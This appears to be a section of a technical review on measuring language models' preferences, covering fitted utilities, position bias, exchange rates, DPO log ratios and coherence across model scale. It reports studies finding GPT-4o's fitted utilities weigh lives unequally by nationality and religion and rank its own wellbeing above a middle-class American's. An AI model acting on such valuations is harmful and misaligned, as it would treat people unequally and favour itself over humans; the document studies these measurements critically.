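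Fitted utilities can also predict most choices well but miss a pattern in the rest. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, such as judging which joke is funnier or whom a runaway car should hit. If a model had one ranking with the same noise on every item, and it chose x over y and y over z at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as it made the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated this condition by more than sampling noise would explain, and violations remained when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one.

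This test is stricter than the Thurstone fit requires, because unequal variances can break the rule even when the ranking is consistent. The outcome with the highest mean may beat a poor one only 60% of the time if its variance is large, while an outcome with a slightly lower mean and a small variance beats the same poor one 98% of the time. Some violations, however, were inconsistent with any ranking. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No choice of means and variances can reproduce this cycle, because in a Thurstone model the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

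### Position bias

If a model always answers "A", it picks the horse when the horse comes first and the kayak when the kayak comes first, so averaging the two orders gives an even split. The fit then assigns the horse and the kayak equal utility, as it would for a model that compared the two options and was indifferent.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that picks the same letter in both orders is usually indifferent between the options. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both. They conclude that GPT-4o always picks "A" to express indifference when the prompt leaves no other way to do so. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick "B" instead.) As further evidence, averaging the two orders gave much better held-out accuracy across a wide range of models.

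A constant bias towards the first option would explain the same results more simply. It would determine the answer when the difference in utility is small, but not when it is large. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" whichever is listed first. Averaging over both orders would improve the fit in this case too, because it cancels most of the bias.

Adding one number to the Bradley–Terry model allows for such a pull. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this version for models that judge the quality of other models' answers. With p for the probability of choosing x, and s for the scores, it is

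ln( p / (1 − p) ) = s(x) − s(y) + a·b

Here a is 1 when x comes first and −1 when it comes second, and b is the strength of the bias. A positive b favours the first option, and a negative b favours the second.

If x scores 1 higher than the other option and the bias toward the first position is 3, the model picks x 98% of the time when x is first and 12% of the time when it is second, for an average of 55%. Without the bias, it would pick x 73% of the time. Averaging the two orders never puts the wrong option ahead, but it makes a clear preference look like near-indifference, and it shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. Cai and colleagues show that, because of this uneven shrinkage, a single set of Bradley–Terry scores generally can't describe the averaged data. Fitting the bias b separately avoids the problem. This works if the comparisons link all the options and at least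 one pair appears in both orders, though other designs can also suffice.

Wang and colleagues randomised which task came first and fitted a position-bias term along with the scores. They found large position biases in several models and removed them from the scores they report. They also added a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise a task that won every comparison would get an infinite score.

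Using one value of b for all pairs assumes that the bias is equally strong for every pair. If a model leans towards "A" on questions about money and towards "B" on questions about animals, some of the bias will remain in the scores.

### Exchange rates

Fitted utilities can also show how much of one thing a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes in the form "N units of X", for instance a number of lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the utilities as before. They then drew a logarithmic curve through the results for each X:

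U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

In this formula, b is the utility of one unit, and a is how fast utility grows with quantity. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The curves fitted most goods closely, and the researchers left out the rest. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities that have equal utility. Calculating it doesn't require a zero point for utility, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves those quantities unchanged.

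For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one life in Japan. US lives also had lower utility than Chinese lives, which had lower utility than Pakistani lives. In a similar experiment on religion, about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. When the goods were years of healthy life for particular people and AIs, GPT-4o's own wellbeing had higher utility than that of a middle-class American.

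An exchange rate of ten can come from a weak preference. Suppose the utility curves for Japan and the United States both have a slope of 0.5, and Japan's is higher by 1.15. Saving N American lives has the same utility as saving one Japanese life when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, which gives N ≈ 10. With variances of 0.5 each, the model would save one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time. If both slopes were 0.1 and the gap were 0.23, the exchange rate would still be ten, but the model would pick the Japanese life only 59% of the time. In the second case the rate is high mainly because the model's answers hardly depend on how many people are saved. An exchange rate is therefore hard to interpret without the slope and the choice probabilities at equal numbers.

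### What the ten-to-one figure means

Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. Olli Järviniemi objected that most people would take this as a prediction about what the model does. They might expect it, for example, to advise sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a military conflict, to count a Japanese life ten times as heavily when comparing charities, or to accept ten times the risk of fatal accidents if it ran a company with American rather than Japanese workers. Researchers could test these predictions in simulations, but Mazeika and colleagues only asked the model which of two descriptions it preferred, then fitted two layers of curves to the answers.

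Mazeika replied that the questions were about saving people from terminal illness, that several wordings gave very similar answers, and that the logarithmic curves lost little information. These points support the measurement, but Järviniemi had objected to inferring conduct from it. Mazeika's reply to that objection was that if a person says they hate people from some country, most of us would find it worrying without waiting to see whether they harm anyone. That is a good reason to study stated preferences, but it doesn't show that they predict behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues separately compared utilities with open-ended answers, but the exchange rates aren't based on that test.

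Another difficulty is that the prompt presents the options as observations and asks about the state of the world they imply, so a model could treat them as two pieces of news. News that a lifeboat has saved ten people from a sinking ferry also implies that a ferry sank, so a preference between two such reports isn't necessarily a preference about whom to save. When one critic reran the experiment with each option stating who would be saved and who would die, the gaps between nationalities became much smaller. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so we should expect different utilities, and that the rates come much closer to one when a model reasons before it answers. Both points suggest that the figure of ten is specific to one prompt, answered without reasoning.

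Trhlik and colleagues tested how much such numbers depend on context. They had five models make the same choices among 50 outcomes with no context, and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. The ranking of the human-life outcomes, which covered seven world regions, was less stable. For one Qwen model, the correlation between the two least similar contexts was 0.42.

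Their exchange rates changed more than the overall ranking did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This rate is a ratio of two utilities, with "no change" as zero, and not a ratio of quantities, so the 2.47 can't be applied directly to the ten American lives. The ratio can also vary widely when either utility is close to zero. Even so, the results support more confidence in the ranking of very different outcomes, such as a nuclear war and a small cash prize, than in any particular rate or the order of similar outcomes.

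### Answers without an attitude

A more basic objection is that a forced answer may not reflect any attitude. A person asked to choose between saving lives in one country and saving lives in another might reject the question but pick a letter because the form required one. That answer would be almost unrelated to what the person would do in a real emergency.

Defenders of the method reply that economists routinely use forced choices and that the fit already allows for a lack of preference, because averaging over the two orders of the options turns random or constant answers into indifference. This deals with answers that have no pattern, but not with a pattern that appears only because the model has to choose.

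*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) looked for such a pattern in GPT-4o, using the same countries as the exchange-rate study. The model compared lives in every pair of countries, in both directions, on a rating scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it rated lives in some countries above lives in others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score.

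Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They note that a model may deny favouring one country when asked directly, while its choices taken together show that it does. "No preference" could be such a denial, since developers have good reason to train models to say that all lives are equal. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than computing exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show how large the rate would be with a neutral option. Random answers would tend to give equal scores on the four-point scale too, so the differences there suggest some lean in the model. But the lean was too weak, or too dependent on the format, to show up once GPT-4o could choose a neutral option.

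## How departure and utility are related mathematically

In reward-based post-training, developers score a model's responses and adjust the model to earn higher scores while keeping it close to the original model. If training did this perfectly, differences in log ratio would be proportional to differences in score. A researcher could then try to predict a model's forced choices from what it writes.

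### From reward to log ratio

Write x for a prompt and y for a possible response. The standard formula has four other parts:

- π_ref(y|x) is the response's probability under the reference distribution, which here comes from the model as it was when reward training began.
- π(y|x) is the response's probability under the model that training produces.
- r(x,y) is the reward, a number for how good the response is. A second network usually supplies it, after learning from people's choices between pairs of responses.
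- β is a positive number that sets the cost of moving away from the reference.

Training looks for the π that maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π‖π_ref). The solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

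Let π* be the distribution in the formula. The quantity that training maximises equals β·ln Z(x) − β·D(π‖π*). The first term depends only on the reference and the reward, so training can't change it. The second term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best π.

In the blog post example, the reference frequencies were 0.5 for football, 0.3 for cooking and 0.2 for chess. Suppose β is 1 and the rewards are 0 for a football post, 0.92 for a cooking post and 1.83 for a chess post. The exponentials of these rewards are 1, 2.5 and 6.25. Multiplying them by the reference frequencies gives 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, which add up to Z = 2.5. Dividing by Z gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the frequencies of the model that kept writing about chess. With β = 2, the same rewards would have raised chess only to 34%.

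Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the log ratio:

r(x,y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, which is too expensive to compute. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, pointed out that it cancels when only the difference between two rewards matters, because Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt:

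r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β · [ log ratio of y₁ − log ratio of y₂ ]

Chess has a log ratio of 0.92 and football has −0.92. The difference of 1.83 matches the difference in their rewards. Adding 5 to all three rewards would multiply Z and every product by the same factor, leaving the frequencies unchanged. Like fitted utilities, log ratios therefore don't set a zero point for reward, and they can't show whether a model's reward is higher for one prompt than for another.

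### Three predictions for one choice

Suppose a researcher now asks the same model to choose between writing about chess and writing about football. There are three ways to predict how often it picks chess.

The model's choice between chess and football might follow the reference frequencies. It would then choose chess 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 29% of the time, which is chess's share of the bloggers' posts on these two topics. If the choice follows the model's own frequencies, the figure is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 71%. If it follows the departures, the figure is 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.4) = 86%, because the model writes about chess 2.5 times as often as the bloggers do and about football 0.4 times as often. With β = 1, this last figure is also the Bradley–Terry probability for a reward difference of 1.83.

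| Choice | Reference frequencies | Model's own frequencies | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess over football | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Chess over cooking | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Cooking over football | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

These are different hypotheses about what a forced choice reflects. If the reference frequencies predict the model's choices, the model chooses as the people in its data would, and post-training has not changed its choices. If the model's own frequencies predict them, the choices reflect everything that makes the model write about a topic, including habits it learned from the bloggers. If the departures predict them, the choices reflect only what the reward added.

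The departures also have a meaning in terms of the human raters. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive what perfect training would produce if the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. With α for the share of raters who prefer y₁ to y₂,

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β)

With β = 1, the blog frequencies imply that 86% of raters preferred the chess post to the football post. With β = 0.1, a 55% majority would have produced the same frequencies. A researcher who doesn't know β can therefore recover the order of the raters' preferences from the log ratios, but not their strength.

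The formula also shows that even after perfect training, the model's ranking can differ from the raters'. If 60% of raters preferred chess and β were 1, the odds of chess against football would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the model would still write about football more often.

### When the measures must agree

A forced choice is a new prompt, x′, and the formula applies to it separately. If the possible answers are "A" for chess and "B" for football, then

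ln( π(A|x′) / π(B|x′) ) = ln( π_ref(A|x′) / π_ref(B|x′) ) + ( r(x′,A) − r(x′,B) ) / β

The forced choice must match the departures if four conditions hold: training has reached the optimum for both prompts, the researcher uses the same reference as training did, the reference gives the two answers equal probability, and the difference in reward between picking one topic and picking the other equals the difference in reward between writing about them. Under these conditions, the model picks chess 86% of the time. In practice, any of them can fail.

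The reference distribution may already favour one of the answers. Buchanan and Foster use no reference distribution and treat the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" as a scaled difference in utility. If the model answered "A" three times as often as "B" before reward training, that tendency contributes ln 3, or about 1.1, to the gap. Averaging over both orders of the options removes a tendency to pick the letter A, but not a tendency to name football because people usually do. Whether to subtract the second tendency depends on what the researcher wants to measure, because it is part of the model's disposition to choose but did not come from the reward.

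The reward may also differ between the prompts. People who enjoyed chess posts may never have rated a one-letter answer about chess. If both letters earned the same reward, the model would choose between them as the reference model does, however often it wrote about chess. Even small changes to the options can affect preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third investment, worse than another option in every respect, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

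The mismatch is larger when the options are states of the world, as they were for Mazeika and colleagues, because the reward in the formula is for a response. A rater can approve of a gripping story about an asteroid impact without approving of asteroid impacts. Post-training could make a model write such stories much more often, giving them a positive log ratio, even if the model still preferred almost anything to an actual impact.

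Reward training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate example answers, rather than from the base model. If the base model is the reference, the log ratio between the finished assistant and the reference is then the sum of the changes from imitation training and reward training. Only the change from reward training has to follow the reward formula.

### Preferences that leave no log ratio

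If the reference model writes about chess 99% of the time, the log ratio for chess can't exceed about 0.01, however large the reward. If training rewards all topics equally, the model keeps the reference model's topic frequencies, and every log ratio is zero.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found leanings of this kind. They prompted Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked words about love and relationships higher. The same difference appeared in the base models, so a researcher who compared each assistant only with its own base model could miss it.

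Christian and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, a researcher can use the formula to treat any model as the reward-trained version of any other, with a reward equal to β times the log ratio plus a constant. They compared the two families by asking what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw log ratios were hard to use because the largest often belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, far above the 0.92 for chess. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. "Freedom" then scored highest, and "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants they compared.

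The weighting makes the score useful for finding visible differences, but the weighted score is no longer the reward in the formula, since a rare response can have a large reward and a tiny weighted score.

The formula gives a reward for any two models, which also limits what it can prove. The lunch model at temperature 0.5 is exactly what ideal training of the original model with a bonus for common words would produce, although nobody trained it that way. The implied reward is evidence of a preference only if it predicts something else, such as how the model ranks new responses or what it picks in a forced choice.

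### Tests of the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula into a training method called direct preference optimization. Earlier pipelines fitted a separate reward network to human choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. Direct preference optimization instead uses the log ratios as the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. For each pair of responses, training raises the log ratio of the one the raters chose relative to the one they rejected, and it makes the largest changes where the current log ratios rank the pair wrongly. With models of up to six billion parameters, the method matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering users.

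Those results show that the log ratio is a good training target. Chen and colleagues tested whether post-trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most did so for fewer than 60% of pairs in common preference datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models scored between 40% and 42%. The scores are low partly because raters often prefer longer responses, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Correcting for length raised the scores to 53% or 54%, still well below what the formula predicts for perfect training.

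They also followed a model called Pythia through direct preference optimization. When its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model had ranked wrongly. The log ratios had mostly moved in the right direction, but not far enough to change the ranking. For example, if the rejected response starts out 100 times as probable as the chosen one and training improves the chosen one's odds tenfold, the chosen response's log ratio is 2.3 higher than the rejected one's, but the rejected response is still ten times as probable.

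The log ratio can therefore show a preference that the model's output frequencies don't. Its sign also needs careful interpretation, because Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which direct preference optimization lowered the probability of both responses. The chosen response can then have a negative log ratio even though the rejected response's probability fell further.

A model can rank answers accurately without being able to write a correct one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. The log ratio was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, yet the model never produced a valid route itself. Razin and colleagues prove that this is possible because the reward only requires valid routes to become more probable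 by a fixed factor, so a probability that starts near zero can stay near zero.

They then compared the log ratio with an explicit reward model, which adds a small output layer to the same network and computes a score from the network's internal representation of the response. In one experiment, they trained both to prefer four handwritten statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both learned to rank the original sentences perfectly. When they paraphrased the sentences, the explicit model still ranked every pair correctly, but the log ratio was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training on the original statements of agreement had made the log ratio rank paraphrases of them below disagreement.

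The difference was smaller with ordinary preference data. For models of one to eight billion parameters trained on general conversations, accuracy on new examples was 75% for the explicit reward and 65% for the log ratio. On paraphrased and translated responses, it was 67% and 60%. But on mathematics and code, the log ratio did better, with 72% against 62%. The log ratio depends heavily on wording, but it isn't a worse measure everywhere.

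Classifying a model's outputs by topic before calculating log ratios, as in the blog example, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The ratio for a topic is the average of the ratios for its individual texts, weighted by how common each text is in the reference. Chess could become 2.5 times as frequent because every kind of chess post did, or because a tenth of the chess posts, say those that open with a joke, became 16 times as frequent while the rest stayed the same. In the second case, the researcher would see a preference for chess even though the reward was for jokes.

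*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that some methods train the log ratio to predict whether a whole response is correct, then use it to score partial responses. That training does not ensure that these partial scores are meaningful.

### Prompted judgments and direct probabilities

None of these tests compares log ratios with a model's answers to a forced choice. The nearest evidence comes from linguistics, where researchers have long compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences with its answer when asked which is better. These studies use the model's probabilities without subtracting a reference, so they bear on the second of the three predictions.

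Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can give a model this phrase and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", or quote the phrase in a question and ask which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy tested six models on four kinds of task, such as predicting a sentence's last word and judging which of two sentences is better English. The direct probabilities were generally at least as accurate as the prompted answers. The two measures agreed less as the prompt became less like next-word prediction.

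Hu and Levy assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities for the next word whether it was continuing a text or answering a question about the next word. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* disputes this. Suppose "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" in 70% of texts. A model that continues the text should write "are" 70% of the time, but a model asked for the likeliest word should say "are" every time, because that answer is most often right. The two probabilities can therefore differ even when the model has no defect.

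The same argument applies to the predictions for chess and football. If the model treats a forced choice as a question with one best answer, 29% becomes almost never, and both 71% and 86% become almost always, so the choice can no longer distinguish the model's own frequencies from its departures. A better test would use topics for which the two predict opposite choices. Suppose football makes up 80% of the reference posts and 60% of the model's, and chess makes up the rest. Football is then the more frequent topic in the model's posts, but the departure is towards chess, so even an all-or-nothing answer would distinguish the two predictions.

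The two methods sometimes favour different sentences, so differences in sharpness can't explain all of their disagreement. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Prompting was more accurate than direct probabilities for models with at least 70 billion parameters, and less accurate for smaller ones.

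Song and colleagues also asked whether a model's answers depend on privileged access to its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict the model's own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting point. They found no advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. This result is for open models without special training, so it doesn't rule out introspection elsewhere, but it is evidence against treating a forced choice as a report of what the model would write.

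Values may show a similar gap. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that models answer related questionnaire items consistently but are less consistent when researchers measure generation probabilities on everyday requests.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) suggests that forced choice can be the better measure when the options are things a model would rarely write. Pasternak tested models on emphasis. For example, after the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the stress in "Phil gave a book to the senator" belongs on "senator", not "book". All 17 models gave the correctly stressed sentence the higher probability more often than chance, but forced choice was far more accurate in the larger Gemma 4 models, reaching 95% in the best case. Pasternak attributes this to assistants seldom adding emphasis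 unprompted, which makes the probabilities of both sentences low and less informative, whereas in a forced choice the emphasis is already in the prompt.

To test this, Pasternak replaced capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for direct probabilities. Forced choice had been significantly better in five combinations of model and prompt, and was now better in twelve. Pasternak compares the two methods to comprehension and production, which can draw on different knowledge in the same model.

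If preferences work the same way, a model could consistently choose a topic that it almost never writes about, and both measurements would be correct. *PairPref* (2026), which tests when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user's preferences, found a comparable gap in more recent models between selecting an appropriate reply and producing one in the same situation. The models it tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

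## Whether choices become more coherent as models grow

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models contradict themselves less often in forced choices, and concluded that language models develop value systems as they improve. Later experiments confirm part of the trend, but the result depends on how researchers measure coherence. Models can also make coherent choices for reasons other than values.

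### Four measures and a baseline

Researchers use four main measures:

- Decisiveness is the average distance of a model's choice probabilities from one half. It is 0 for a model that flips a coin and 0.5 for one that never wavers.
- The cycle rate is the share of triples in which the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x.
- Held-out fit is the share of unused choices that the fitted utilities predict correctly.
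- Agreement with expected utility is how close the fitted utility of a lottery comes to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

As a baseline, a model that chose at random would produce a cycle in one triple out of four. Three options make three pairs, and choosing at random in each pair gives eight equally likely patterns. Six of them fit a ranking and two are cycles, one in each direction.

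A model with a perfectly consistent ranking can still produce cycles if its answers are noisy. Suppose it picks soup over pasta 60% of the time and pasta over eels 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it then picks soup over eels 69% of the time. With one answer per pair, 22% of such triples will be cycles, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. If the two 60% figures rise to 90%, the rate drops to 2%, although the ranking is the same. A fall in the cycle rate may therefore mean only that a model has become more decisive. Lowering the temperature would also reduce the cycle rate.

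The lottery measure is stricter. If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 has a utility of 0, a ticket with an even chance of each should have a utility of 1. A utility of 0.3 or 1.7 would still rank the ticket between the two amounts, but it would fail the lottery test. But a model that is indifferent between everything passes, so the lottery measure means little unless the model is also decisive.

### The trend across models

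Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and five proprietary chat models on their 500 outcomes. The higher-scoring models did better on all four measures. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples were cycles.

"Scale" in these results means a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across academic and professional subjects. Larger models tend to score higher, but so do models with better training data or post-training, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of size. MMLU also requires the model to answer with a letter. A model that leans towards "A" whatever the options are will lose marks on MMLU, and its preferences will also look inconsistent because its choices change when the options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues report that such order effects become rarer in larger models, which could account for some of the gain in coherence.

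Wang and colleagues repeated the test with enacted choices, using 20 models from ten providers. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, because the newer models score too close to the top of MMLU for it to separate them. Their design included 2,400 triples of questions and 1,680 triples of work tasks. On questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (r = −0.67) and were more decisive (r = 0.51). Six other measures had correlations with the cycle rate between −0.64 and −0.82. One of the six was the model's release date (r = −0.69), so the data can't show whether capability matters or only newness.

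The cycle counts come from the raw choices, which still contain position bias. Because the experimenters randomised the order of the options, a model that always took the first one would in effect choose at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was strong enough to decide at least 76% of choices between equally good options. For questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models. For work tasks, it was only −0.25 across 13 models and not statistically significant (p = 0.42). That result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.70 to 0.35, so it is unclear whether there is a trend on work tasks.

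Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whether or not position bias caused the cycles. Those figures are the right ones for judging whether a model can be money-pumped. But they don't help the argument that values emerge with capability, because a model that stops favouring the first option has become better at comparing two texts, a skill it would need for any question.

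Reasoning before answering may also explain part of the trend. Six of the nine models that scored below 30 on the capability index answered without reasoning, compared with three of the eleven that scored higher. On work tasks, the average position bias was about four times as large in models that never reasoned as in those that could. A comparison across all 20 models can't separate the effects of capability and reasoning.

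### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied model size and reasoning separately and used a harder test of coherence, which was whether a preference extends to new options. They cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the point that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Checking the fit on held-out pairs only partly addresses this problem, because those pairs contain the same outcomes as the pairs used for fitting.

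For example, a model that prefers a modest flat to a new car, and a better flat to the modest one, should also prefer the better flat to the car. If it picks the car over the better flat, its preferences form a cycle.

The experimenters took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-tier ladder. They used GPT-5.5 to check that the tiers were in a clear order, and kept 100 of 146 ladders. They then paired every tier with 30 fixed statements and asked each model about each pair 20 times, half in each order, at temperature zero. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven tiers of one ladder beat one statement. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the tiers improve.

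On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Models tested on direct comparisons between two tiers of the same ladder picked the better tier at least 90% of the time, so the models could recognise the order of the tiers. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning. A curve has a "clear trend" if a statistical test detects an ordered effect of the tier on the model's choices.

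| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

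Within the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model passed most often, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't come from size. They suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs may even make it more coherent, though they didn't test this.

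They also conclude that reasoning matters more than size. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full model without it. The evidence from other models is weaker. With reasoning, Opus and Nemotron gained four points or less, and GLM-4.5 lost nearly nine.

The pass rate is also flawed because a flat curve never falls and so always passes. A model that answered "A" to every prompt would have a win rate of exactly one half at every tier and pass 100% of the time. A flat curve can be sensible, since any apartment, however shabby, should beat an asteroid impact, but the pass rate doesn't distinguish sensible flat curves from insensitive ones. Opus with reasoning has the highest pass rate and the lowest share of clear trends, and reasoning reduced the share of clear trends in all six models. Some of the apparent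 gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves. In the GPT-5.4 family, tiers predicted held-out choices better with reasoning, though mainly in Nano, so the gain there is probably not all an artefact.

Ajayi and colleagues used the base version of GLM-4.5 as a baseline, and it passed only 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. Taken at face value, post-training made far more difference than size did in the GPT-5.4 family. But 87.4% of the base model's curves had a clear trend, so its choices were far from random. In their appendix, Ajayi and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the trend test as detecting only increases. A difference in scoring may have contributed, because they read the base model's probabilities directly, and exact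 probabilities can reveal tiny dips that 20 nearly identical answers at temperature zero would hide.

The ladder results are compatible with a cycle rate below 1%. Most random triples from a list that includes kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroid impacts contain very different outcomes, while neighbouring tiers on a ladder differ only a little. A curve also fails if the win rate falls from 95% to 90%, even though that drop doesn't create a cycle in the majority choices. Capable models seem to order very different outcomes reliably and similar ones much less reliably.

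### One ranking or several

A model may also have cycles because it draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. Imagine a model that uses one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

1. soup, pasta, eels
2. pasta, eels, soup
3. eels, soup, pasta

Soup beats pasta in two of the three rankings, pasta beats eels in two, and eels beat soup in two. The majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

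Chawla and colleagues built a statistical model on this idea. With πₖ for the share of answers that come from ranking k, θᵢₖ for the score of option i in that ranking, αₖ for the share of pure guesses and σ for the Bradley–Terry curve, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

The mixture allowed up to five rankings, and its predictions were tested on held-out pairs. Its advantage over a single Bradley–Terry ranking was largest for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes.

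The number of rankings needed to describe a model's answers didn't fall steadily with capability. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B fit a single ranking that favored sparing children and pregnant women. Describing the answers of the smaller, older Gemma 3 12B took about two rankings. But for judging jokes, the older model's answers fit one ranking, while the newer model's took about three. Human answers to the car dilemmas also split into three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so a single ranking would match people as a group poorly, even if it were coherent.

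Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, with the violations drawn from seven principles such as loyalty and sanctity. Each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They read the probabilities from the first token, which avoided sampling noise.

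In 60% of the sets, the majority choices fit a single ranking. This is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues present it as weak structure. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and only about one in 416 of the possible patterns of choices fits a ranking. The rankings were mostly weak, however, and the model followed one with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 13% of sets.

Only 22% of sets fit a mixture of rankings. In such a mixture, a model that picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time must pick x over z at least 80% of the time, and the same constraint applies to every triple. If the model picks x over z only 60% of the time, its majority preferences contain no cycle, but no mixture of rankings can produce its choices.

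The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly. Chawla and colleagues also compared their mixture with Bradley–Terry models rather than with a Thurstone model, so some of its advantage may come from options about which the language models answer erratically. The evidence is strong against a single ranking with uniform noise, but much weaker for several distinct value systems inside a language model.

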